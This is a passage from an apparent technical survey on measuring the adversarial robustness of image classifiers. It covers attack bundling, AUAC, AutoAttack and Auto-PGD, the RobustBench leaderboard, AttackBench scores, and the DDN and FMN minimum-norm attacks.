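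Averaging each attack's perturbation sizes over images, before taking the smaller of the two for each image, can give the wrong ranking even when both attacks rank the defences the same way. Suppose that on defence A, two images each need a perturbation of 7 under either attack. On defence B, PGD needs 4 for the first image and 12 for the second, while the trust-region attack needs 12 and 4. Defence B averages 8 under each attack, so it appears more robust than A. But an attacker who runs both attacks needs only 4 for each image on B, compared with 7 on A.

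Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls the per-image method attack bundling and points out that ignoring it can overstate accuracy by close to 100 percentage points as the number of attacks grows. If ten attacks each fool a different tenth of the images, accuracy is 90% under each attack but zero under all ten combined. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. PGD and the trust-region attack might therefore fool mostly the same images, but the published averages are not enough to determine whether they do.

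Combining the two attacks means taking the smaller of their two distances for each image. The trust-region attack returns a distance, and a binary search on the budget can find one for PGD, as in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Bouniot and colleagues published only averages, but the combined AUAC cannot exceed the lower of the two separate AUACs. On CIFAR-100, with a maximum budget of 16, these upper limits are 28.59% for ATDA, 27.80% for both SAT and mixed training, and 27.25% for Mądry's method. ATDA has the highest limit, but the combined AUACs could rank differently because some limits may be looser than others.

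Even the combined result could be far too high. Bouniot and colleagues also used PGD to test the public weights of another defence, Prototype Conformity, on CIFAR-10, and measured 32.32% accuracy at a budget of 8 and an AUAC of 26.47% up to 30. For what appears to be the same network, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports 89.16% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.28% at a budget of 8. Even if accuracy stayed at 89.16% up to that budget, the AUAC up to 30 could not exceed 24.0%.

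### The choice of maximum budget

Bouniot and colleagues give every AUAC for two maximum budgets, 16, their limit for barely visible changes, and 30, their limit for keeping the subject recognisable. On CIFAR-10, SAT has the highest AUAC for both. With a maximum of 30, its AUAC is 35.12% under PGD and 41.85% under the trust-region attack, compared with 31.54% and 36.07% for Mądry's method.

On CIFAR-100, the maximum matters more. With a training budget of 8, the lower of the two AUACs for each defence is:

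| Training | Up to 16 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 27.25% | 16.14% |
| Mixed | 27.80% | 16.13% |
| ATDA | 28.59% | 17.11% |
| SAT | 27.80% | 19.27% |

ATDA has the highest AUAC when the maximum perturbation budget is 16, and SAT has the highest when it is 30. Average accuracy between those budgets, calculated from each network's two AUACs, was 8.6% for SAT and 4.0% for ATDA under PGD, and 9.5% and 7.6% under the trust-region attack. SAT ranks higher with the larger maximum because it keeps more accuracy under large perturbations.

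Bouniot and colleagues argue that a model should still do fairly well on a visibly altered image if a person can recognise the subject. But recognition becomes difficult as the perturbation limit approaches 30, so accuracy there is a weaker measure of resistance to adversarial examples, and 16 seems the better limit for comparing defences.

The AUAC removes the need to choose a single test budget, but the ranking can also depend on the maximum budget. Among the SAT networks for CIFAR-100, the one with σ = 100 was more accurate than the one with σ = 1 at budgets below 5, and less accurate above 5. The σ = 100 network would therefore have had the higher AUAC for any maximum up to 5, but its AUAC up to 16 is lower, at 27.59% compared with 29.69% for σ = 1.

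## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks on each image, keeps the best result and uses the same settings for every network. It has become the usual test for new defences, and the RobustBench leaderboard runs it on every entry.

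### Two weaknesses of standard PGD

Croce and Hein blamed many overstated robustness results on PGD's fixed step size, its cross-entropy loss, and testers who ran no other kind of attack. With a fixed step size, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and extremely small steps did not reach a higher final loss. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. The best step size also varied between networks.

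The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident. PGD's signed step ignores the size of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm, but one that the computer rounds to zero gives PGD no direction to step in. Large logits alone can cause this. Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant changes the softmax probabilities but not the label, because the classes stay in the same order. The table shows the effect of this scaling on the two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, at the image (0.6, 0.5).

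| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Probability of the wrong class | Gradient for the first pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.047 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 300 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ | −1 × 10⁻¹²⁷ |

Networks usually compute in single precision, which cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the last gradient becomes exactly zero. PGD then never moves from the original image, whatever the budget, even though the boundary is 0.1 away in all four rows.

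Croce and Hein found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 defence from the 2019 paper *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. Almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the robustness measurement much more accurate.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The user chooses only the number of steps. It works as follows:

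1. Take a signed gradient step and project the result back into the budget, as in PGD. The step size starts at 2ε.
2. Move three quarters of the way to that point, add a quarter of the previous move, and project again. The added part is called momentum.
3. Remember the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there.
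5. After halving, continue from the image with the highest loss.

In a 100-step run, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early steps are long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and the attack later searches near the best image found. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the step size starts at 16. If the attack halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, the final value is 0.125.

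This gets PGD out of loops like the earlier one, where it kept moving between 0.03 and 0.06 in steps of 0.03, on either side of a peak at 0.04. Only half of those steps raise the loss, so Auto-PGD would halve the step size and return to 0.03, which has the higher loss if the loss falls off equally on both sides of the peak. Without momentum, the next step reaches 0.045, and after another halving the attack reaches 0.0375.

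Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest. The other two loss functions use the logits directly.

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
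| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The loss mattered more than the step size. Replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowered the average by 0.8 points under cross-entropy, and changing Auto-PGD's loss lowered it by another 5.5. Auto-PGD is also not always stronger than plain PGD. With cross-entropy, it beat all six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and on those a fixed step of 2ε worked best, which makes PGD behave much like a random search. Doldo and colleagues later found that plain PGD did better on five of seven networks.

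### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the logit margin by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the true class's logit, z_r is the largest logit among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits.

If the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first belongs to the true class, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Adding 10 to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by 1,000 gives −2,000/4,000, which is still −0.5. Because these changes leave the loss the same at every image, they leave its gradient the same too, so inflating the logits can't hide the gradient. The same multiplication would change the plain margin from 2 to 2,000. The margin's gradient doesn't vanish when the margin is large, as the gradient of cross-entropy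 does, but extreme rescaling could in principle still cause numerical trouble.

The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct and becomes positive when it is wrong. The loss can rise without bringing the predicted label closer to changing. If the last two logits in the example fell to −3, the loss would rise to −0.25 although the margin would still be 2. This seems to do little harm in practice. On individual networks, attacks using the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points lower.

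AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one chosen wrong class with logit z_t:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

The denominator has to change because the original one would equal the numerator when the target class ranks third. The loss would then stay at −1 and have no gradient.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The other two members of the ensemble work differently from PGD. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, with no fixed limit on its size. Like DeepFool, it treats the decision boundary as flat and moves towards it, but it favours points near the original image. When the label changes, FAB moves part of the way back towards the original and searches for a closer adversarial example. AutoAttack counts the result as a success if the perturbation is within the budget.

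Square Attack uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification. The squares become smaller as the search continues, and the attack may need many attempts.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted how many forward and backward passes each attack needs for an image that it fails to fool:

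| Attack | Runs per image | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 steps | 5,000 |

AutoAttack runs them in this order and skips images that an earlier attack has already fooled, so only images that withstand every attack need the full 9,727 passes. Croce and colleagues give an example with the RobustBench code, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and only the two forms of Auto-PGD. The network classified 46 of the images correctly. The cross-entropy attack fooled it on 19 of these, and the DLR attack fooled it on one of the remaining 27, which left an accuracy of 52%. A plain PGD attack from another library had left 58%.

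AutoAttack does not include the trust-region attack by Yao and colleagues or the one by Brendel and colleagues that follows the decision boundary. FAB is its only unbounded attack.

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. Targeting was usually worth the extra computation on colour images, where it strengthened the DLR attack on 35 of 36 networks, in three cases by more than 11 points. On MNIST, the untargeted attacks were usually stronger than the targeted ones, but Square Attack did better than both.

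### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers on defences. On 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those. On the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the developers had used 180 restarts of a PGD variant with 200 steps each. Some developers had tested on only part of the test set, so differences of about a point may mean little.

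The table shows five of the networks. The last comes from a 2020 paper that replaced the usual training loss.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| MIT, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
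| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Replaced training loss, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

The MIT CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell by three points. (Its reported figure here is slightly higher than the 45.8% in the MIT group's paper.) All three gradient attacks gave almost the same result on it, as one would expect if its gradients are informative. On the other CIFAR-10 networks the attacks disagreed by tens of points, and each attack except targeted DLR failed badly on at least one network. Across all 49 networks, targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, compared with 89 for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. Much of AutoAttack's reliability therefore comes from targeted DLR, with the other attacks included in case it fails.

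They also tested nine cases with randomised defences. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that they may be classified correctly on a new random draw. For Auto-PGD, they averaged 20 gradients at each step. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine cases, by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

### Choosing which class to attack

The gain from targeting comes from a weakness in attacks that pursue whichever wrong class is currently ahead. Suppose the attacker may change one pixel by an amount δ between −0.1 and 0.1, and the true class's margins over two wrong classes are:

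Class A: 0.3 − 2δ

Class B: 0.4 + 5δ

The margin over class A is smaller at first, so an attack that reduces the smallest margin raises the pixel. The attack stops at δ = 0.1 with a margin of 0.1 left. Lowering the pixel by 0.1 would have reduced the margin over class B to −0.1 and changed the label. An attack with a random start finds this change only if it starts below about δ = −0.014, which happens 43% of the time.

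Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) proposed the MultiTargeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, a year before AutoAttack. It runs PGD against each wrong class separately, and it always succeeds in this example. They proved that it finds the best perturbation for any linear classifier if it tries every wrong class. The margin over one class is linear in the pixels, so following its gradient leads to the lowest point. The smallest of several margins, however, can have more than one low point, and the start determines which one the attack reaches. No such guarantee exists for deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues built examples in which ordinary PGD does better.

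In simulations on random three-class linear classifiers, ordinary PGD with two restarts fooled 96.2% of those that could be fooled. The rate fell to 92.4% when an attack could reach only one of the two wrong classes. Attackers are likely to face this situation on a good classifier, which has few wrong classes nearby.

MultiTargeted reduced the MIT CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.03%, leaving one fewer test image correctly classified than AutoAttack did. Gowal and colleagues also lowered the MIT MNIST network's accuracy to 88.21% with ordinary PGD after tuning its settings, compared with 88.50% for AutoAttack. They found the usual settings (signed steps of about ε/10 and the cross-entropy loss) suboptimal on every network they had tested over the previous year. A well-tuned PGD attack can therefore match or beat AutoAttack. AutoAttack's advantage is that it needs no tuning, since developers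 have little incentive to tune attacks thoroughly against their own defences.

With 100 or 1,000 classes, attacking every wrong class takes too much computation, and the nine that AutoAttack chooses may not include the vulnerable one. MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues, takes the 100 classes with the highest logits and divides each margin by the length of its gradient. It then attacks the nine classes with the smallest results, using Auto-PGD and the DLR loss. In the one-pixel example, the results are 0.3/2 = 0.15 for class A and 0.4/5 = 0.08 for class B, so MALT would try B first. On one ImageNet photograph, AutoAttack failed to change the classification, but MALT succeeded by targeting the class that ranked 52nd by logit.

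Yao and colleagues had chosen the trust-region attack's target by the same rule, though they kept only the best class instead of nine.

Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on nine leading networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and found that it succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did. On eight of the networks it also succeeded on a few more, lowering accuracy by a further 0.01 to 0.07 percentage points, or at most seven images in 10,000. Its practical advantage is speed. MALT needs at most 1,900 passes per image, and in timed runs it was about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100.

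Some work from 2025 changed how attacks search for adversarial examples. For example, Tao and colleagues used new step sizes for each pixel, and Doldo and colleagues used early stopping. The CIFAR leaderboards of April 2026 list no score as lowered by an attack published in 2025 or 2026.

### The rules of RobustBench

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench on the view that a standard attack can measure most defences accurately if the leaderboard excludes those likely to defeat it. They accept a defence only if it meets three conditions:

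- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image.
- It does not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image.

These conditions correspond closely to the three forms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. They exclude defences that round pixel values, resize the image at random or search for a cleaner version of it. They would exclude such a defence even if it worked, and a tester would have to evaluate it with an adaptive attack.

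The rules allow some defences with misleading gradients. The k-winners-take-all network is on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and JumpReLU with a fixed threshold would apparently qualify, since most of its gradients are not zero. In April 2026, the leaderboard listed neither JumpReLU nor Sinkhorn adversarial training.

The leaderboard shows each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy under any valid attack. It ranks networks by best known robust accuracy. Anyone can submit a new defence or a stronger attack.

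### The leading scores in 2026

According to RobustBench, the leader on CIFAR-10 in April 2026 was a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained in 2024. The table lists the leaders on three datasets, with weight counts derived from the standard network designs.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Network | Unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 366 million weights | 93.68% | 73.71% |
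| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, 267 million weights | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, a vision transformer with 197 million weights | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ranking has changed little recently. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 robust networks from the leaderboard in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. The leaderboard depends on submissions, so it may omit the most robust published networks. For example, the ImageNet ranking that Croce and colleagues publish with their code does not include the networks from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which were adversarially trained at a larger scale.

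The MIT network is 79th on CIFAR-10 with 44.04%, so the best score has risen by almost 30 points since 2017. Larger networks and more training images account for much of the gain. The MIT network has about 46 million weights, and the leader has about eight times as many. The leader was trained on 300 million synthetic images, although the leaderboard lists it as using no extra data. The CIFAR-100 leader was trained on 50 million.

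RobustBench entries give a rough idea of how network size and synthetic images affect robust accuracy. In one 2021 paper, networks trained with 100 million synthetic images had robust accuracies of 58.50% for a small ResNet-18 and 63.38% and 66.10% for two larger networks. A 2020 network of the largest size, trained without synthetic images, has 57.14%, slightly less than the ResNet-18. A 2023 network of that same largest size, trained with 50 million images from a better image generator, has 70.69%. Training methods also changed between papers, so the images don't explain all of these differences.

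Robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained ones. Bunzel compared pairs with exactly the same design, where published figures existed, and found an average gap of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Where AutoAttack still overstates robustness

For most adversarially trained networks, nobody has found an accuracy much lower than AutoAttack's. For eleven entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the lowest known accuracy comes from combining AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, and it is only 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points below the AutoAttack result. This supports AutoAttack's figures less than it seems to, because MultiTargeted and MALT are closely related to Auto-PGD and may fail on the same images.

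Certified bounds provide an independent check on AutoAttack for a few networks. One CIFAR-10 entry has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proof of robustness for 32.24% of the images, so AutoAttack overstates the network's robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. For an MNIST network trained with the same method, the figures are 93.96% and 93.32%. But certified training makes a network easier to attack accurately, so the error could be larger on other networks.

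The large errors come from defences that add something to a robust network and disturb its gradients. MeanSparse, from 2024, removes small variations in a network's activations by replacing values close to their mean with the mean. It has a similar purpose to JumpReLU and also needs no adversarial training of its own. Another defence adds a neural ODE, a block based on differential equations. The table compares these defences with the networks they started from.

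| Addition | Original network, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| MeanSparse, ImageNet Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

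Every addition appears to help under AutoAttack, but each modified network does slightly worse than the original when the attack is better. Testers attacked the CIFAR networks with MeanSparse using Auto-PGD with BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function on the backward pass. For the neural ODE, they added adversarial examples made on the original network.

These errors are large enough to change the ranking. MeanSparse leads on none of the three datasets by best known accuracy, but Bunzel used the AutoAttack figures and therefore named a MeanSparse network as the most robust on all three.

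AutoAttack can warn testers when the accuracy it reports may be too high, but it does not do so in every such case. The April 2026 leaderboard marks the result as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE and for k-winners-take-all, but not for the MeanSparse networks. On k-winners-take-all, a longer search with Square Attack and one restart of Auto-PGD lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack left a much lower accuracy than that on another network with this defence.

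A fixed public test also lets developers adjust a defence until it passes, without necessarily making it more robust. Croce and colleagues accept adaptive attacks on the leaderboard partly because of this risk. The rules limit the problem on the leaderboard, but many papers report AutoAttack results for defences that the rules would exclude. One such defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", adds random noise, and AutoAttack overstated its CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 50 points.

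## AttackBench and attack frontiers

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one perturbation budget, while an unbounded attack returns a distance for each image. Comparing them requires a common scale and a limit on computation, since a weaker attack can look stronger if it runs longer. AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, provides both. It tests 20 attacks, many in versions from several software libraries, for a total of 102 implementations when each norm is counted separately.

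### Equal queries and a common score

Each attack may use up to 2,000 queries per image, which usually means 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. AttackBench counts queries by wrapping the network in its own code, so the attack needs no changes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress. The wrapper also keeps the smallest perturbation that fooled the network, because some implementations return only their last one.

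Bounded attacks such as PGD need a search over budgets to find the smallest distance at which they succeed. AttackBench runs them ten times per image at different budgets and divides the queries among the runs, which leaves PGD about 100 steps per run. For L-infinity, the first budget is 1 on the 0–255 scale. The budget doubles after a failure or halves after a success until one budget has failed and another has succeeded. The remaining runs are a binary search between the two. If an attack needs a change of at least 5 to fool the network, it fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8, and the last six runs locate the distance to within about 0.06.

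The optimality score compares areas under accuracy curves:

score = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

Here A is the area under the attack's curve. A* is the area under the best curve, which uses the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Both areas are measured up to the budget where the best curve reaches zero. A₀ is the area up to the same budget for an attack that never succeeds, which equals the network's ordinary accuracy multiplied by that budget. An attack scores 0% if it finds no adversarial examples and 100% if it matches the best curve.

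Suppose a network classifies three images correctly, and two attacks find these distances on the 0–255 scale:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Image 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Image 3 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Area up to 10 | 6.67 | 6.33 | 5.33 |
| Score | 71% | 79% | 100% |

The best curve reaches zero at 10, so A₀ is 10. Each area is the average of the capped distances, as with the AUAC of Bouniot and colleagues. Attack A scores (10 − 6.67)/(10 − 5.33) = 71%. Its average distance before capping is lower than attack B's, 6.67 against 7, but attack B scores higher because its distance of 12 is capped at 10.

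The image that needs the largest perturbation sets the scale for all the others. If both attacks needed a distance of 100 for the third image, their scores would rise to 98%, even though attack A's distance for the second image would still be twice the best one. An attack can therefore score near 100% despite large errors on individual images when a few images need very large perturbations.

### The leading attacks and PGD's rank

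Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images. The CIFAR-10 networks were an undefended one, one with certified training, two with different forms of adversarial training, and a k-winners-take-all network, whose gradients are misleading. These are the highest average scores on the five:

| Rank | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
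| 1 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, targeted, 97.6% |
| 2 | Auto-PGD, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% |
| 3 | Auto-PGD, targeted, 92.2% | Basic iterative method, 94.6% |
| 4 | PDGD, 91.7% | PGD, 93.2% |
| 5 | FMN, 90.8% | PDPGD, 90.8% |

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), fast minimum-norm (FMN), PDGD and PDPGD are unbounded attacks. PDGD and PDPGD are related methods that adjust the trade-off between distance and misclassification as they run. Bounded attacks take the first four places for L-infinity, even though the task is to find small perturbations. PGD is fourth, just behind the basic iterative method, its predecessor without the random start. For L2, the best implementation of PGD averages 83.0% and ranks eighth of 15 attacks. On ImageNet, DDN leads for L2 and targeted Auto-PGD leads for L-infinity, and PGD is outside the top five for both.

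Implementation matters as much as the choice of attack. For L2, PGD's average score ranges from 55% to 83% depending on the library. One library's Auto-PGD uses five random starts instead of one, which uses up the allowed queries before the search reaches small budgets. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to the pixel values, this lowers its score from 91% to 26%. On ImageNet with L-infinity, Auto-PGD scores 39.1% in its original code, which uses the cross-entropy loss, and 97.0% in a library that uses the DLR loss.

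Cinà and colleagues count five coding errors but describe only three. One is the crash in the original code for Brendel and colleagues' boundary attack. Another is that one library's DeepFool can crash on certain labels when it processes images in batches. The third is that another library's FMN crashes when it limits the number of altered pixels.

### Where the trust-region attack ranks

AttackBench tests the trust-region attack of Yao and colleagues in its original code and in one of the six libraries covered, with two settings for each. The better setting ranks 15th to 24th of the 42 L2 implementations, depending on the network, and 15th to 20th of the 33 L-infinity implementations. In a ranking that keeps only the best implementation of each attack and averages over the five networks, the trust-region attack is tenth of 15 for L2 and seventh of 12 for L-infinity.

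The table compares it with a leading attack for each norm. The figures in brackets are the shares of images that the network misclassified by the end of the attack, including those it got wrong beforehand.

| CIFAR-10 network | Trust region, L2 | DDN, L2 | Trust region, L-infinity | Auto-PGD, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.1% (99.6%) | 98.0% | 84.9% (100%) | 99.0% |
| Certified training | 70.2% (77.9%) | 88.7% | 88.1% (99.6%) | 97.8% |
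| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 79.6% (100%) | 97.9% | 77.6% (100%) | 99.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 73.4% (58.8%) | 83.2% | 64.2% (99.3%) | 93.2% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 74.7% (37.5%) | 96.6% | 92.1% (100%) | 98.4% |

For L-infinity, the trust-region attack gives good rough results with very little computation. On the undefended network it used about 24 queries per image, compared with about 1,900 for Auto-PGD. DeepFool used 95 and scored only 67.0%. The trust-region attack leaves almost the whole query budget unused, so it could easily add a final binary search between its last two images.

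It often failed to reach the boundary for L2. On the last network in the table, it used 1,589 queries on average and succeeded on just over a third of the images, so many runs probably reached the query limit. Longer steps might have helped.

Its score of 74.7% on that network is also hard to trust. One library's version of Auto-PGD made a single forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it never searched for a perturbation. It still scored 70.9% on the same network, when the formula should have given it zero. The published scores apparently include credit for images on which the attack failed, so the trust-region attack's true L2 scores are probably lower on the three networks where it failed often. Its L-infinity scores should be sound, since it almost always succeeded under that norm.

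The benchmark also includes Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, the two attacks that Yao and colleagues had set out to improve on. The average L2 scores are 81.8% for Carlini-Wagner, 77.4% for the trust-region attack and 40.6% for DeepFool. This order broadly agrees with the original CIFAR-10 results, although the limit of 2,000 queries handicaps Carlini-Wagner, which runs for far longer by default.

### How DDN and FMN shrink a perturbation

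DDN and FMN keep searching after they cross the boundary. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, introduced DDN to avoid Carlini-Wagner's slow search for the constant c, whose best value on MNIST ranged from 1/2,048 to 32 depending on the image. DDN keeps the size of the perturbation as a separate number and repeats three steps:

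1. Move the image a set distance in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss.
2. Multiply the size by 0.95 if the image before this move fooled the network, or by 1.05 if it did not.
3. Stretch or shrink the whole perturbation to exactly that size, and clip the pixel values.

The attack returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the network. Near the boundary, successes and failures tend to alternate. A success and a failure together multiply the perturbation's size by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the size falls by 0.25% every two steps. Meanwhile, the gradient keeps turning the perturbation towards a part of the boundary that may be closer.

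On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, DDN reached an average L2 distance of 0.150 in 4.7 seconds total, using 100 gradients per image. Carlini-Wagner reached 0.154 in half an hour, using about 36,000 gradients per image. On ImageNet, DDN averaged 0.383 in under ten minutes, and Carlini-Wagner averaged 0.469 in 35 hours. DeepFool did about as well as DDN on ImageNet, with an average of 0.380 and a lower median. But on the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool averaged 1.49, compared with 0.67 for a longer run of DDN.

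DDN works only with the L2 norm. FMN, from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), extends DDN's approach to L-infinity and to norms that favour changing few pixels. It is essentially PGD with a budget that changes at every step. FMN uses the logit margin instead of the cross-entropy loss, and keeps the perturbation within the budget without forcing it to use the full amount. It sets its first budget with DeepFool's linear rule. After the first success, it multiplies the budget by 1 − γ when the current image fools the network and by 1 + γ when it does not. The factor γ shrinks during the run, so the perturbation swings less around the boundary.

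In the earlier example of DeepFool overshooting, the boundary was at 0.133, but the attack moved 0.3 and stopped. FMN with γ close to 0.3, and gradient steps long enough to fill each budget, would continue as follows:

| Step | Budget | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.210 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.147 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.103 | correct |
| 5 | 0.134 | wrong |

After five steps, the best perturbation is less than 1% above the minimum.

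Shrinking can't help if the search has headed for the wrong part of the boundary. In the example with the hidden second pixel, FMN would start by changing only the first pixel, as DeepFool does, and settle near 0.3 instead of 0.08. But FMN can start from an image of another class, as Brendel and colleagues' boundary attack does, and would then find the closer boundary.

FMN's developers compared it with PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images, giving each attack 1,000 queries. At an L2 budget of 0.15, FMN fooled a ResNet-18 on 65.8% of the images and PGD on 61.7%. At a very small L-infinity budget, FMN did better than PGD on one network and equally well on the other. In AttackBench's L-infinity results on CIFAR-10, PGD averages 93.2% and FMN 90.4%, but on the network trained with extra data, FMN scores 98.7% and PGD 95.9%.

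Tuning improves FMN further. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) adjusted its loss function, optimiser and step sizes separately for each network in *HO-FMN*. On seven of nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and all three ImageNet ones, a single run of the tuned attack gave lower L-infinity robust accuracy than a single run of Auto-PGD. The tuned attack produced a whole accuracy curve in about 5 seconds, while Auto-PGD with a binary search needed about 20. However, tuning one version took more than four minutes, and they tried 12 versions per network, so tuning would take longer than the time it saved on one small test.

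### Is the trust-region attack a standard?

Apart from the JumpReLU and Sinkhorn experiments, few studies seem to treat the trust-region attack as the standard unbounded attack. The FMN experiments compared FMN with Carlini-Wagner, DDN, FAB and the boundary attack, but not with the trust-region attack. Only one of the six libraries in AttackBench contains it, and Scionis and colleagues did not include it in the attack pool for their July 2026 study. DDN was available when Bouniot and colleagues ran their tests in 2021, and would have been a stronger choice for L2. For L-infinity, FMN or Auto-PGD with a search over budgets usually finds smaller perturbations than the trust-region attack does. The trust-region attack is still useful when a tester can run only a few dozen queries per image.

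### Building an ensemble under a query budget

No single attack in AttackBench matches the best curve, because different attacks succeed on different images. Scionis and colleagues call this curve the attack frontier and look for a combination of attacks that comes close to it with little computation. Their pool for L2 and L-infinity contains DDN, FMN, PDGD, PDPGD, ALMA, and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its budget during the run, as FMN does. Most of these attacks can also restart from random points or target chosen classes.

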